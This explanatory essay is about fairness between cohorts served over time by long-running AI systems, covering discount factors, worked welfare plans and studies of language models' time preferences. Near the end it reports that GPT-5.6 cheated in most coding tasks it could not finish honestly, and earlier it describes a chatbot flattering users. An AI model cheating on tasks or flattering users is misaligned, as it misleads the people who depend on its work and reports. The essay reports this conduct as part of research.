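# Fairness across time for long-running AI systems that serve populations

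## What must a long-running AI system decide about people served at different times?

Fairness across time concerns how much weight an AI system should give to the welfare of people it serves at one time relative to the welfare of people it serves at another. The problem arises whenever a system runs for months or years and affects a whole population, such as software that renews prescriptions, an algorithm that recommends where refugees should settle, or a chatbot with a billion users. Each action affects the people present at the time, and many actions also change what later people face, because the system learns from the result, uses up a resource, or leaves the population healthier or sicker. Whoever writes the system's objective therefore decides how to distribute welfare between earlier and later people, even if nobody involved thinks of it that way.

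The pilot of Nolla Derm, an app that prescribes acne treatments in Utah without an office visit, deliberately gives early patients more physician review than later ones. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the software prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the results daily. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample. How much human checking a patient gets therefore depends on how many people signed up earlier. This gives the most protection to early patients, who would probably be the least protected in a system that learns by trial and error without a doctor's oversight.

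### The basic terms

The people a system affects in one period form a *cohort*. The welfare of the first cohort is u₁, the welfare of the second is u₂, and so on. The sequence u₁, u₂, u₃, … is a *welfare stream*, and a rule for fairness across time is a rule for comparing such streams.

The standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) lists its components as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on s and a. For a prescription system, the state might hold the patients' health and the software's current error rate, and the actions might be to approve a request or to pass it to a doctor. The *reward* is the number designers set the agent to maximise. Here it stands for the welfare of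 the cohort served, unless stated otherwise. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it is *stationary* if the choice depends only on the current state and not on the date.

A starting state and a policy together produce a welfare stream. The first cohort gets u₁ = r(s₁, a₁). The action then moves the system to some new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s₁, a₁), and there the policy picks an action a₂(s′). The second cohort's expected welfare is therefore

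u₂ = Σ P(s′ | s₁, a₁) · r(s′, a₂(s′)),

where the sum runs over all possible states s′. Later terms follow in the same way, each averaging over every path that leads to its period. The point to notice is that a₁, the treatment of the first cohort, appears in the formula for the second. An action that is best for January's patients can lower u₂, and one that costs them something can raise it.

Jonsson remarks that one can read the rewards either as payouts to a single, infinitely lived consumer or as the utilities of future generations. The ethics differ considerably between the two readings, although the mathematics is the same.

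### Returning people and new arrivals

Some systems serve the same people repeatedly. Utah lets software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, so a patient who stays with the service returns between four and twelve times a year. The same patient can therefore be served in both a bad month and a good one.

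Other systems serve new people each time. GeoMatch, an algorithm from the Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford and ETH Zurich, recommends places where refugees are likely to find work. The lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement* describes how the algorithm uses the outcomes of refugees already settled to adjust later assignments. A family normally gets only one initial placement, so if the early recommendations were poor, data from the families who received them improves placements only for other families.

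Most large consumer systems mix the two. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 800 million weekly users of its chatbot ChatGPT in October 2025. CTV News reported that the figure was 900 million by late February 2026, and that the company announced later that year that it had passed one billion active users. In any month, the users of such a service include people who have used it for years and people who have just started.

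In *Fairness in Repeated Matching* (2025), the same people are present in every round, and fairness comes from trading off what each receives over time. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) distinguishes settings where the agent meets every individual at every step from settings where it meets only some of them at a time. In the second kind of setting, one can define fairness between individuals only over a history, because no single step includes everyone.

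*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) gives an example in which an agent hands out a donut and a cake each round, one to Alice and the other to Bob. Alice gets 0.5 from the donut and 0.2 from the cake, while Bob gets 0.5 and 0.3. A rule that looks only at the current round and makes the worse-off person as well off as possible gives Alice the donut every time, because Bob gets 0.3 from the cake and Alice would get only 0.2. After ten rounds Alice has 5 and Bob has 3. A rule that keeps running totals would correct this by giving Bob the donut in some rounds. But if each round brought a new pair of strangers, the totals would not belong to any one person, and the agent would have nobody to compensate.

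The mixed case is harder than either. Suppose Alice is alone for ten rounds and Bob joins in the eleventh. A rule based on totals then favours Bob until his total catches up with Alice's, which includes benefits she received before he arrived. Kumar and Yeoh think this could be unfair to Alice. They propose multiplying the old total by a fixed factor below one each round before adding the new benefit. With a factor of 0.9, a benefit from ten rounds ago counts for about a third of its original size. They also discount for a computational reason, since undiminished totals grow without limit and leave a learning agent with ever more states to tell apart. They give no reason to consider any one factor the fair one, so someone has to choose it.

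### Three plans

Suppose a system serves one cohort a month, all cohorts are the same size, and welfare is scored from 0 to 10. Its operators can choose among three plans. Plan A gives every cohort 6 forever. Plan B gives each cohort 2 for the first 12 months while the system learns, then 7 forever. Plan C gives each cohort 8 for the first 24 months, then 5 forever, perhaps because it starts with more staff than the budget can sustain.

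| | Months 1–12 | Months 13–24 | Month 25 onward | Sum over 5 years | Sum over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 360 | 720 |
| Plan B | 2 | 7 | 7 | 360 | 780 |
| Plan C | 8 | 8 | 5 | 372 | 672 |

(Plan B changes course in month 13, yet a stationary policy can produce it, provided the state records how much the system has learned.)

Under Plan A, no cohort falls below 6, and no cohort can complain that it was made worse off for another's comfort. Plan A never has the highest sum, whatever the horizon. Plan C has the highest sum until month 66, when Plan B matches it at 402, and Plan B has the highest sum from then on. Anyone who considers Plan A the fairest must therefore care about something other than the sum, such as the position of the worst-off cohort or evenness for its own sake.

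The case for Plan B rests on how many people it benefits. Compared with Plan A, 12 cohorts lose 4 points each, 48 in all, and every later cohort gains 1. Total gains equal total losses by month 60, and the surplus then grows without limit. Rejecting Plan B would deny a benefit to an unlimited number of people for the sake of twelve cohorts. But those twelve cohorts still live at 2, whatever later cohorts gain. Their loss is a *transient harm*, meaning that it falls within finitely many periods and so does not affect the long-run average, the limit of (u₁ + … + u_T)/T as T grows. Plan B's average is 7, and it would still be 7 if the first year had been at 0 or the bad period had lasted a decade.

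Plan C does nearly the opposite. Compared with Plan A, the first 24 cohorts gain 2 points each, again 48 points in total, and every later cohort loses 1, which cancels the total gain by month 72. Someone who expects the operators to replace the system within five years may well prefer Plan C, since it has the highest sum over that period and its worst-off cohorts are only one point below Plan A. Someone who expects the system to last will see two years of gains followed by a loss for every later cohort.

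The choice of plan also depends on whether the system serves the same people throughout. If the same patients stay for ten years, Plan B gives each of them one bad year and nine good ones, an average of 6.5 a month, compared with 6 under Plan A and 5.6 under Plan C. Many people would choose that for themselves. If different patients arrive every month, some get 2 and others get 7. Whether the good months make up for the bad ones then depends on whether benefits to some people can compensate for losses to others, rather than on what is prudent within one life.

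In a mixed population, how well a plan serves a patient depends heavily on when the patient joins. Plan B is the worst of the three for a patient who joins in month 1 and stays three years, who collects 192 points under it, 216 under Plan A and 252 under Plan C. But it is the best for a patient who joins a year later and stays just as long, who collects 252 points under Plan B and 216 under each of the others.

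### What the example assumes

Using these numbers requires a way to measure welfare. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no robust evidence yet on benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, once safety was better established. That order is sensible, but it means officials know least about how the service affects the people it serves first. They did have grades for the cases in which software and clinicians disagreed, ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Such grades rank cases but cannot show whether a fall in welfare from 6 to 2 is four times as bad as a fall from 7 to 6, and Plan B's break-even date depends on that.

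The example also assumes that a point is worth the same in month 3 as in month 50. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) makes this assumption explicit, stating that different generations' preferences can be combined only if their utilities are comparable. The kind of comparability needed depends on the rule, and a measure can provide one kind without the other. Adding up gains and losses requires a common unit, so that one cohort's loss of 4 outweighs another's gain of 1. Finding the worst-off cohort requires a common level, so that a 5 for one cohort is actually lower than a 6 for another.

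The comparison also assumes that the operators know the outcomes. Plan B's later cohorts get 7 by stipulation, but a real learning period may not improve later results. The Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers is testing GeoMatch, and researchers warn that the promised better chances of work are not materialising, according to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*. If they are right, the early cohorts bear a burden that brings later cohorts no benefit.

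The length of the early phase depends on the number of requests rather than the calendar. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians are to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The service received 2,317 requests from January through September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. A patient who signs up late could therefore still be in the early phase if medicines in their group are seldom requested.

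Finally, real cohorts are rarely equal in size, and pilots start small. Suppose Plan B's first 12 cohorts have 100 people each and all later ones have 1,000. Summed over people, the early loss is 4,800 points and the later gain is 1,000 points a month, so Plan B overtakes Plan A in month 17 instead of month 61. Counting people rather than months makes an early sacrifice much easier to justify, even though each person in the pilot loses just as much.

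### From generations to cohorts

Economists studied these questions long before learning agents existed. In 1928, the Cambridge mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount one generation's utility relative to another's, according to *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020). A literature on infinite welfare streams followed. Asheim's *Intergenerational Equity* (2010) reviews the rules from that literature, partly by their axioms and partly by how they perform in simple conflicts between present and future, in the context of global warming. The choice between Plan A and Plan B is such a conflict.

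The operations researchers David Blackwell and Arthur Veinott studied the same streams for a different reason. They wanted to compare policies in an MDP when a reward counts equally at every date. Jonsson observed that their condition, with rewards read as the utilities of generations, is the economists' axiom that all generations receive equal treatment. Pitis applied the idea to AI agents that serve successive generations of principals, the people on whose behalf an agent acts, and discussed treating each time step as a separate generation. In that approach each generation has preferences about every period, whereas in the three plans only a cohort's own welfare counts.

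Ideas about fairness between generations apply only partly to long-running AI systems. *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser, 2025) describes dilemmas between generations as asymmetric, because people alive now have the power to decide, and as lacking reciprocity, because later people cannot repay earlier ones. Reciprocity is also lacking when a system serves new people each month, though less so when people return, as in economic models with overlapping generations. In climate policy, the people who decide are also the ones who would have to restrain themselves, and the usual fear is that they will neglect the future. This asymmetry fits AI systems poorly, because their operators need not belong to any of the groups served and can sacrifice the first people served as easily as the last.

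## What does a discount factor do to people served later?

A *discount factor* is a number γ between 0 and 1 by which the weight of welfare shrinks with each further period. An agent with a discount factor ranks welfare streams by their discounted sum:

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + γ³u₄ + …

A point of welfare for the first cohort counts in full, a point for the second counts γ, a point for the third γ², and so on. With γ = 0.99, the second cohort has 99% of the first cohort's weight, and a cohort a hundred periods later has 37%. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this case, so multiplying the sum by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average:

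(1 − γ)(u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …)

This normalised form ranks streams in the same order and is easier to read because its values stay between 0 and 10. A plan that gives every cohort 6 has a value of 6 whatever γ is.

The discount factor applies once per step, so its effect on people depends on how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99, someone served a year later counts 89% as much as someone served now if steps are monthly, 59% if they are weekly, about 2.6% if they are daily, and about 6 × 10⁻³⁹ as much if they are hourly. If an engineer moves an agent from daily to hourly decisions without changing γ, a person's weight halves with every 69 hours of delay instead of every 69 days. To keep the old weights, the engineer would have to set γ to the 24th root of 0.99, about 0.99958.

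### The three plans under discounting

Under Plan B, the first 12 months have a total weight of 1 − γ¹², and all later months have a total weight of γ¹². Its normalised value is therefore 2(1 − γ¹²) + 7γ¹², or 2 + 5γ¹². Plan C has 24 months at 8 and then 5 forever, so its normalised value is 8(1 − γ²⁴) + 5γ²⁴, or 8 − 3γ²⁴. Plan A's normalised value is 6.

Plans B and C tie when γ¹² is about 0.808, or a monthly γ of about 0.982. Plan C comes first below that value, and Plan B comes first above it. Plan A never comes first, because Plan B beats it whenever γ¹² is above 0.8 and Plan C beats it whenever γ¹² is below about 0.816, which together cover every possible γ. The two ranges overlap when γ is between roughly 0.9816 and 0.9832, and there Plan A comes last.

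### Official discount rates

Governments also discount when they compare projects whose costs and benefits fall in different years. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the UK guidance on appraising public projects, changed its approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. The headline rate fell from 3.5% to 3% a year, according to the University of York (2026). Circular A-4, the US guidance on cost-benefit analysis, requires discount rates of both 3% and 7%, according to the official note *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. A November 2023 revision had set the default at 2%, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

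An annual rate r corresponds to a monthly factor γ of (1 + r)^(−1/12), which is about 0.9975 for 3% and 0.9944 for 7%. Plan B ranks first at both rates. But these rates apply to money, whereas γ in the example applies to welfare. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the independent review that led to the UK change, Freeman and Groom (2026) build their 3% from several parts. They start with 0.5% for pure time preference (giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later), add 1.875 points for expected growth in consumption, and subtract 0.5 points for the possibility of economic disasters. They round the resulting 1.875% to 2% after comparing it with bond yields and other evidence, then add 1 point for risk.

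Only the 0.5% rate is directly comparable with a discount factor on welfare. It corresponds to a monthly γ of about 0.99958, which happens to match the hourly factor above to five decimal places. Applying this factor every hour halves a person's weight in 69 days, while applying it every month takes 139 years to do the same.

Individuals are much less patient than governments. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments that puts people's average discount rate at about 33% a year, though with massive uncertainty. At that rate, Plan C ranks first.

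| | Annual rate | Monthly γ | Weight of a cohort 10 years later | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK review, pure time preference only | 0.5% | 0.9996 | 95% | 6.98 | 5.03 |
| UK headline rate | 3% | 0.9975 | 74% | 6.85 | 5.17 |
| Higher US rate | 7% | 0.9944 | 51% | 6.67 | 5.38 |
| γ = 0.99 with monthly steps | 12.8% | 0.99 | 30% | 6.43 | 5.64 |
| Individuals in experiments | 33% | 0.977 | 6% | 5.76 | 6.30 |
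| γ = 0.99 with daily steps | about 3,800% | 0.737 | practically 0 | 2.13 | 8.00 |

No finance ministry would consider the rate in the last row, but a designer can set it unknowingly by choosing a factor that looks close to 1.

### Pure time preference

Ramsey's objection to discounting later generations has support outside his utilitarian tradition. John Rawls, perhaps the best-known critic of utilitarianism, also saw no grounds for pure time preference. The basic reason, according to the philosopher Simon Caney, is that when people live doesn't affect how much they deserve or how pressing their needs are. For example, a patient who asks for a prescription in March needs it as much as one who asked in January.

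In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (δ is economists' symbol for the rate of pure time preference), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen finds a gap in this argument. A man can care more about his wife than about others without thinking that others have a lower moral status. Parents may likewise favour their children, and their grandchildren somewhat less, so each generation may give less weight to its descendants the more distant they are. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship.

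Mogensen's argument supports less discounting than one might expect. People owe their descendants extra concern on top of what they owe any stranger, and only the extra fades over the generations, so a descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. The economist William Nordhaus used a constant 1.5% a year in his work on climate policy, which would reduce a person's weight to 1/1,710 after 500 years. Mogensen considers this excessive clan loyalty and suggests that the weight should never drop below 1/500. An agent with γ = 0.99 and daily steps goes below that minimum in about 20 months.

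The argument from kinship does not apply to most AI systems. The people who use a chatbot in May are not the children of those who used it in January, and the operator is normally a stranger to both. Mogensen accepts that kinship gives no reason to discount between unrelated strangers at different dates. He avoids this problem in climate policy by taking the viewpoint of everyone now alive, since all later people will be their descendants. But over a few years, most of a system's later users are already alive, so that viewpoint includes them. An operator may owe something special to its existing customers, which would favour them over future ones, but the group of existing customers changes every month.

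Derek Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when it comes to inflicting grave harm. Mogensen replies that most people would think it worse to sacrifice their own child than a stranger. He adds that large policies change which people are born, so people in the distant future may not be worse off than they would otherwise have been. The second reply doesn't help the designer of a prescription system, because most of the patients it will serve three years from now will exist whatever the system does.

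The economist Kenneth Arrow defended discounting because he thought the present generation would otherwise have to sacrifice too much. According to Mogensen, Arrow calculated that a society with no pure time preference should save at least two-thirds of its income, and he found this unacceptable. The same worry applies to Plan B. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Plan B would still beat Plan A if the bad period at the start lasted seven and a half years instead of one, and at 0.5% that period could last almost 45 years.

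But a lower γ is a poor remedy, because it raises the weight of early cohorts whether or not they are badly off. Any γ low enough to rank Plan B below Plan A also puts Plan C first, and Plan C gives its early cohorts 8 while everyone after month 24 gets 5. Someone who thinks no cohort should get as little as 2 can set a minimum instead of lowering γ.

### Richer successors

Growth is the largest part of the UK discount rate. If people are going to be richer, an extra pound will do them less good. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) reports that Arrow thought this reason for discounting fairly uncontroversial. Freeman and Groom assume that consumption grows by 1.5% a year and that an extra pound is worth 2.4 times as much to someone with half another person's income.

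This is a reason to discount money, but a welfare score already reflects how much good the money does, so discounting the score for growth counts the effect of growth twice. The version of the Green Book that Freeman and Groom reviewed had a separate rate of 1.5% for health, on the argument that the effect of rising wealth was not relevant to health. Freeman and Groom would rather convert health into money, let its value rise by about 2% a year and then apply the ordinary rate, and they expect much the same results. An analyst should not apply the full 3% without including the rise in value, because that would undercount later patients.

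The argument is about who is worse off, and timing matters only because later people are usually richer. Suppose the scores in the three plans were incomes. Under Freeman and Groom's assumptions, an extra unit in month 13 of Plan B would be worth about a fifth as much as one in month 1, because the month 13 cohort has 7 and the month 1 cohort has 2. In Plan C, an extra unit in month 25 would be worth 1.8 times as much as one in month 1. Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that climate change could make later generations very poor, so the right discount factor for goods may be greater than one.

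### Uncertain effects

Operators know less about what a system will do in five years than about what it will do next month, which is a reason to adjust the forecast. Suppose the learning in Plan B succeeds with probability p, and welfare otherwise stays at 2. Later cohorts' expected welfare is then 2 + 5p, and Plan B beats Plan A only if p is above 80%, even with γ very close to 1. The researchers who doubt that GeoMatch is improving refugees' chances of work would presumably choose a lower p for a system like GeoMatch.

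Lowering γ instead would give less weight to uncertain harms as well as uncertain benefits. The fall to 5 under Plan C is no less serious if the actual level could be 4 or 6.

Risk can even justify giving later benefits more weight. Freeman and Groom add 1 percentage point to the discount rate for ordinary projects, whose benefits tend to be largest when society is doing well. For projects that pay off in a crisis, such as pandemic preparedness, they subtract half a point to get a rate of 1.5%. By this reasoning, hospital triage software whose main value lies in the next epidemic should have a discount factor closer to 1 than software that is most useful in good times. Freeman and Groom also note that an analyst can adjust the estimated benefits for risk and leave the discount rate unchanged.

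### Mathematical convenience

Without discounting, each of the three plans has an infinite sum, so the plans cannot be ranked by their sums. With γ below 1 and welfare no higher than 10, the sum cannot exceed 10/(1 − γ). Discounting also simplifies the computation. The value of a state equals the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and each time the agent repeats this calculation for all states, the largest possible error in its estimates is multiplied by γ.

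These are good reasons for an engineer to set γ below 1. But they give no basis for choosing between 0.98 and 0.99, and that choice determines whether Plan B or Plan C ranks first.

Arrow also argued, following the economist Tjalling Koopmans, that treating all generations equally leads to a logical inconsistency. Chichilnisky and colleagues call this his strong argument. It concerns infinite streams of welfare, and they avoid it by assuming that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and that each person's welfare has an upper and a lower bound. Both assumptions are easy to accept for a software service.

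### The chance that the system shuts down

Those assumptions lead them to a rule they call extinction discounting, which weights each generation by the probability that it will exist and counts everyone who exists equally. They reach it by imagining someone who does not know which possible person they will be, or whether they will exist. Stern's review of the economics of climate change set the rate at 0.1% a year on this basis, compared with Nordhaus's 1.5%.

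For an AI system the corresponding event is retirement. If the system has a constant chance h of shutting down after each month, it serves cohort t with probability (1 − h)^(t−1). The expected total welfare of the people it serves is then

u₁ + (1 − h)u₂ + (1 − h)²u₃ + …

which is the discounted sum with γ = 1 − h. The system's expected life is 1/h months, so Plan C comes first if that is less than about 57 months, and Plan B comes first if it is longer. Growth in the number of users works in the opposite direction. Growiec and Prettner multiply the probability of survival by the size of the population. On that basis, a service with a 2% monthly chance of closing and 3% monthly growth should give each cohort about 1% more weight than the one before, for as long as the growth lasts.

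This reasoning is sound only if nothing the system did matters to anyone after it closes. An agent's rewards end at shutdown, but the people it served go on living with the results. A refugee family may stay for years in the town that an algorithm recommended, and a patient may still have side effects from a drug when the app that prescribed it no longer exists. If T is the last month of operation and v stands for welfare after that, the full total is

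(u₁ + … + u_T) + (v_{T+1} + v_{T+2} + …)

and a factor of 1 − h leaves out everything in the second bracket. The omission is harmless if v is the same under every plan. Otherwise it can reverse the choice.

Suppose the chance of closure is 2% a month, for an expected life of 50 months. The normalised values are then 6.15 for Plan C, 6 for Plan A and 5.92 for Plan B. If all patients move to the same clinic after the shutdown and have a welfare of 6 there under every plan, Plan C gives the highest expected total. But suppose welfare after the shutdown is 5 under Plan C, because the system overused antibiotics and they no longer work well, and 7 under Plan B, because any successor can use the knowledge gained. Later cohorts then get 5 or 7 whether or not the system is still running. With Stern's 0.1% as the only discount, Plan B is worth almost 7 and Plan C about 5, so by choosing Plan C the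 agent has picked the worst of the three.

Growiec and Prettner draw a similar distinction for human beings. In their model, a selfish individual discounts for the risks of their own death and of human extinction. A family line of constant size discounts only for extinction, since births make up for deaths. Retiring an AI system is usually more like a death than an extinction, because the population is still there and another service or a human professional takes over.

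They also describe a vicious circle in which people who acknowledge a greater risk of extinction become more impatient, and therefore have less incentive to invest in preventing it. Something similar could happen to an operator who expects the system to close after about four years. On that assumption, the operator would rank Plan C first, and the drop in welfare in month 25 may then cause the system to be closed.

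Freeman and Groom recommend removing the risk of obsolescence from the discount rate. The older guidance had combined it with individual mortality and catastrophe in a single figure of 1%, in unspecified proportions. They would instead include it in the estimates of costs and benefits, where an analyst can specify which effects stop and which continue. A designer can do the same in a Markov decision process by adding states for the period after shutdown, with rewards equal to the welfare of the people the system affected. This is harder than choosing a γ because someone has to forecast how those people will fare without the system and decide how far ahead to look.

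For projects that affect several generations, Freeman and Groom also want analysts to report the undiscounted benefits for each period, so that people can discuss fairness separately. For Plan B, the report would show twelve months with a benefit of 2, which a reader couldn't infer from the normalised value of 6.85.

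## What time horizons do present AI systems have, and why are they often short?

How far ahead an AI system looks depends on more than its discount factor. Designers also decide how long to wait before recording whether an action turned out well, and a trained language model may show a time preference of its own when offered a choice between money now and more money later. A system's horizon can be long by one of these measures and short by the others.

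Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, give a formula that separates the discount factor from the feedback period. The ideal objective for Pinterest, which recommends images, would be the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R_t is 1 if the user returns within a period Δ after recommendation t, and 0 otherwise. Here γ determines how much the success of later recommendations matters when the system chooses the present one, while Δ determines what counts as success. An engineer could set γ to 0 and Δ to a month, so that the system picks each image for its effect over the next month but never plans a sequence of images. Or γ could be close to 1 and Δ a single day. No discount factor gives any weight to an outcome that nobody records.

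### Horizons in training

Most of the public evidence comes from recommender systems, which deal with the same people for months or years. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), engineers commonly train these systems to predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item. The system then shows the item with the highest predicted engagement, which amounts to a discount factor of zero (γ = 0). YouTube's production system worked this way when *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) tested an alternative that maximised engagement over a fixed number of days. The alternative discounted by elapsed time instead of by step, so a person's weight did not depend on how often the system made decisions.

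Many systems that plan ahead stop at the end of a session. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender, trained on a public dataset, in which each step is one track and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A "like" ten tracks later counts 35% as much as one now, and a "like" in the next session doesn't count at all. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) doesn't guarantee a long horizon either. Matveev and colleagues point out that some deployed systems use it to match the scores of a ranking model, without trying to maximise long-term reward. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026) describes a system that plans phone notifications over a period such as one day.

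Some designers have chosen longer horizons. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) sets γ to 1 within a session and discounts only between sessions, because otherwise the user's later visits would hardly matter. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), a step is a day and the horizon is several months. The discount comes from a fixed daily chance that the user stops using the app, much like the chance of shutdown discussed above. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) describes γ as a clinical choice and compares effective horizons, 1/(1 − γ), from 1 to 50 days. Even at 50 days, someone served a year later has less than a thousandth of the weight of someone served today, so Plan B's gains would count for almost nothing.

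A system can also look further ahead for some people than for others. *AdaGamma* (2026) varies the discount factor with the user's state. In a four-week test at JD Logistics, it raised orders per user while the rate of coupon spending stayed nearly the same. More orders don't necessarily mean that users are better off, and users would have no way of knowing which horizon applied to them.

Most of these systems restart their time horizon with each user or session. The music recommender adds up rewards separately for each session, so it gives April's listeners as much weight as March's. But its objective leaves out any effect that one person's treatment has on other people later. This omission is harmless if users hardly affect one another, but it matters a great deal if the system uses up a shared resource or could learn something from today's users that would help next year's.

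For language models, the time horizon usually ends when the task does. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) defines the standard objective as a sum of rewards that stops at the last step of an episode, with or without discounting. If the episode is a coding task, what later happens to the people who use the code doesn't count toward the objective, however close the discount factor γ is to 1. Developers of commercial models rarely publish these settings, so it's hard to say what horizons they train with.

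### Alignment myopia

Companies commonly tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate responses or choose the better of two, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method relies on the doubtful assumption that what people prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them over time. The paper calls the resulting neglect of later consequences alignment myopia.

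One example is a year-long study of cancer specialists, in which AI raised productivity at first while the specialists gradually lost expertise. Another is a chatbot that flatters the user by taking their side in a quarrel. This is comforting and probably gets a good rating, but it can make the user less willing to repair the relationship. In both cases the benefit comes early enough for a rating to capture it, and the harm comes later.

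These harms mostly affect the person who gave the rating. But Denton and colleagues also describe harms to other people, which are more relevant to fairness between cohorts. If people get answers on demand and learn less, they may also contribute less to the general knowledge that everyone relies on, though this is still speculation. Someone rating an answer in January has no reason to lower the rating because of how the answer might affect a person who starts using the system in June.

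The argument is convincing about what ratings miss but weaker on how much harm follows, because it draws together existing studies and does not compare models trained on short-term and long-term feedback. Denton and colleagues accept that training is not the only cause of these harms and that some benefits last. For example, AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network.

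A longer feedback period is not enough either. Recommender systems moved from clicks to retention, but people can keep returning to a service because they are addicted to it. Retention is also often measured over short periods. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a Pinterest experiment with about 12 million users in each group, tracked return visits on the same day and within seven days. In their own work at Pinterest, Wang and colleagues replace retention with signals from the current session, such as saving an image. Part of their case is that people return about two hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and it does not show whether the longer sessions did people any good.

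### Patience in models' choices

Researchers measure the time preferences of language models with questions designed for people. The Kirby questionnaire offers 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. Researchers use the answers to estimate a discount rate k, where an amount A received after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. A higher k means more impatience. With k = 0.01, a sum received in 100 days is worth half as much as the same sum today.

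Early models seemed to discount future rewards very steeply. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated discount rates of roughly 170% to 220% a year for a GPT model, depending on the language of the question. *LLM economicus?* (2024) gave models a choice between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years, and found that every model discounted more steeply than humans do.

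In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between about 20 cents sooner and 20 cents later, and asked where they would first switch to the later payment. The answers implied discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, the lowest and highest values the questions allowed. The researchers then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini shifted by close to 0.33, the full width of that range. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future, while Grok-3 gave the same answer every time.

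Newer models look much more patient. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave the Kirby questionnaire to seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 times in each of five conditions. Without added pressure, the models' median discount rates (k) ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006. At those rates, a reward loses half its value when delayed by between five and a half months and nine years. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found k below 0.005 for small Qwen models, compared with about 0.013 for humans. At the human rate, a reward loses half its value after about 11 weeks.

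But these numbers are not stable. When Ozer and Nti told models that they were under pressure, k rose 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold when the same sentence followed an earlier set of answers. They think the follow-up works as a cue to answer differently. If k = 0.0003 described how a model weighs welfare, a 12.6-fold rise would cut the weight given to someone served a year later from 90% to 42%, so designers could not rely on that weight.

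*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that many models, including several reasoning variants, make choices that do not follow any regular discount curve. In a more basic test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models either $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and specified a deadline of between one and five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, still chose the larger sum about half the time. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, got at least 95% right.

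Even if k were stable, we could learn little from it about fairness between cohorts. The questions used to estimate it are about whether one recipient would wait for a larger sum, and a good answer depends on interest rates and how urgently that person needs the money. They don't cover whether a patient in March matters as much as one in January. How long people will wait for their own money doesn't determine whether they favour existing customers over future ones. In a pilot test by Ozer and Nti, a Qwen model picked the later sum every time, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need money urgently and has no time preference of its own. That reasoning is sensible for payments to an AI, but it doesn't help predict how the model would divide appointments between this month's patients and next month's.

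A better test would describe different people with equal needs at different dates, and ask the model to choose between plans such as A, B and C. Researchers would also have to watch what the model does as an agent, because its stated choices can differ from its actions. GPT-5.6 never chose the dishonest shortcut in 200 dilemmas that Ozer and Nti described to it, but it then cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks that it could not complete honestly.

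### Why designers keep horizons short

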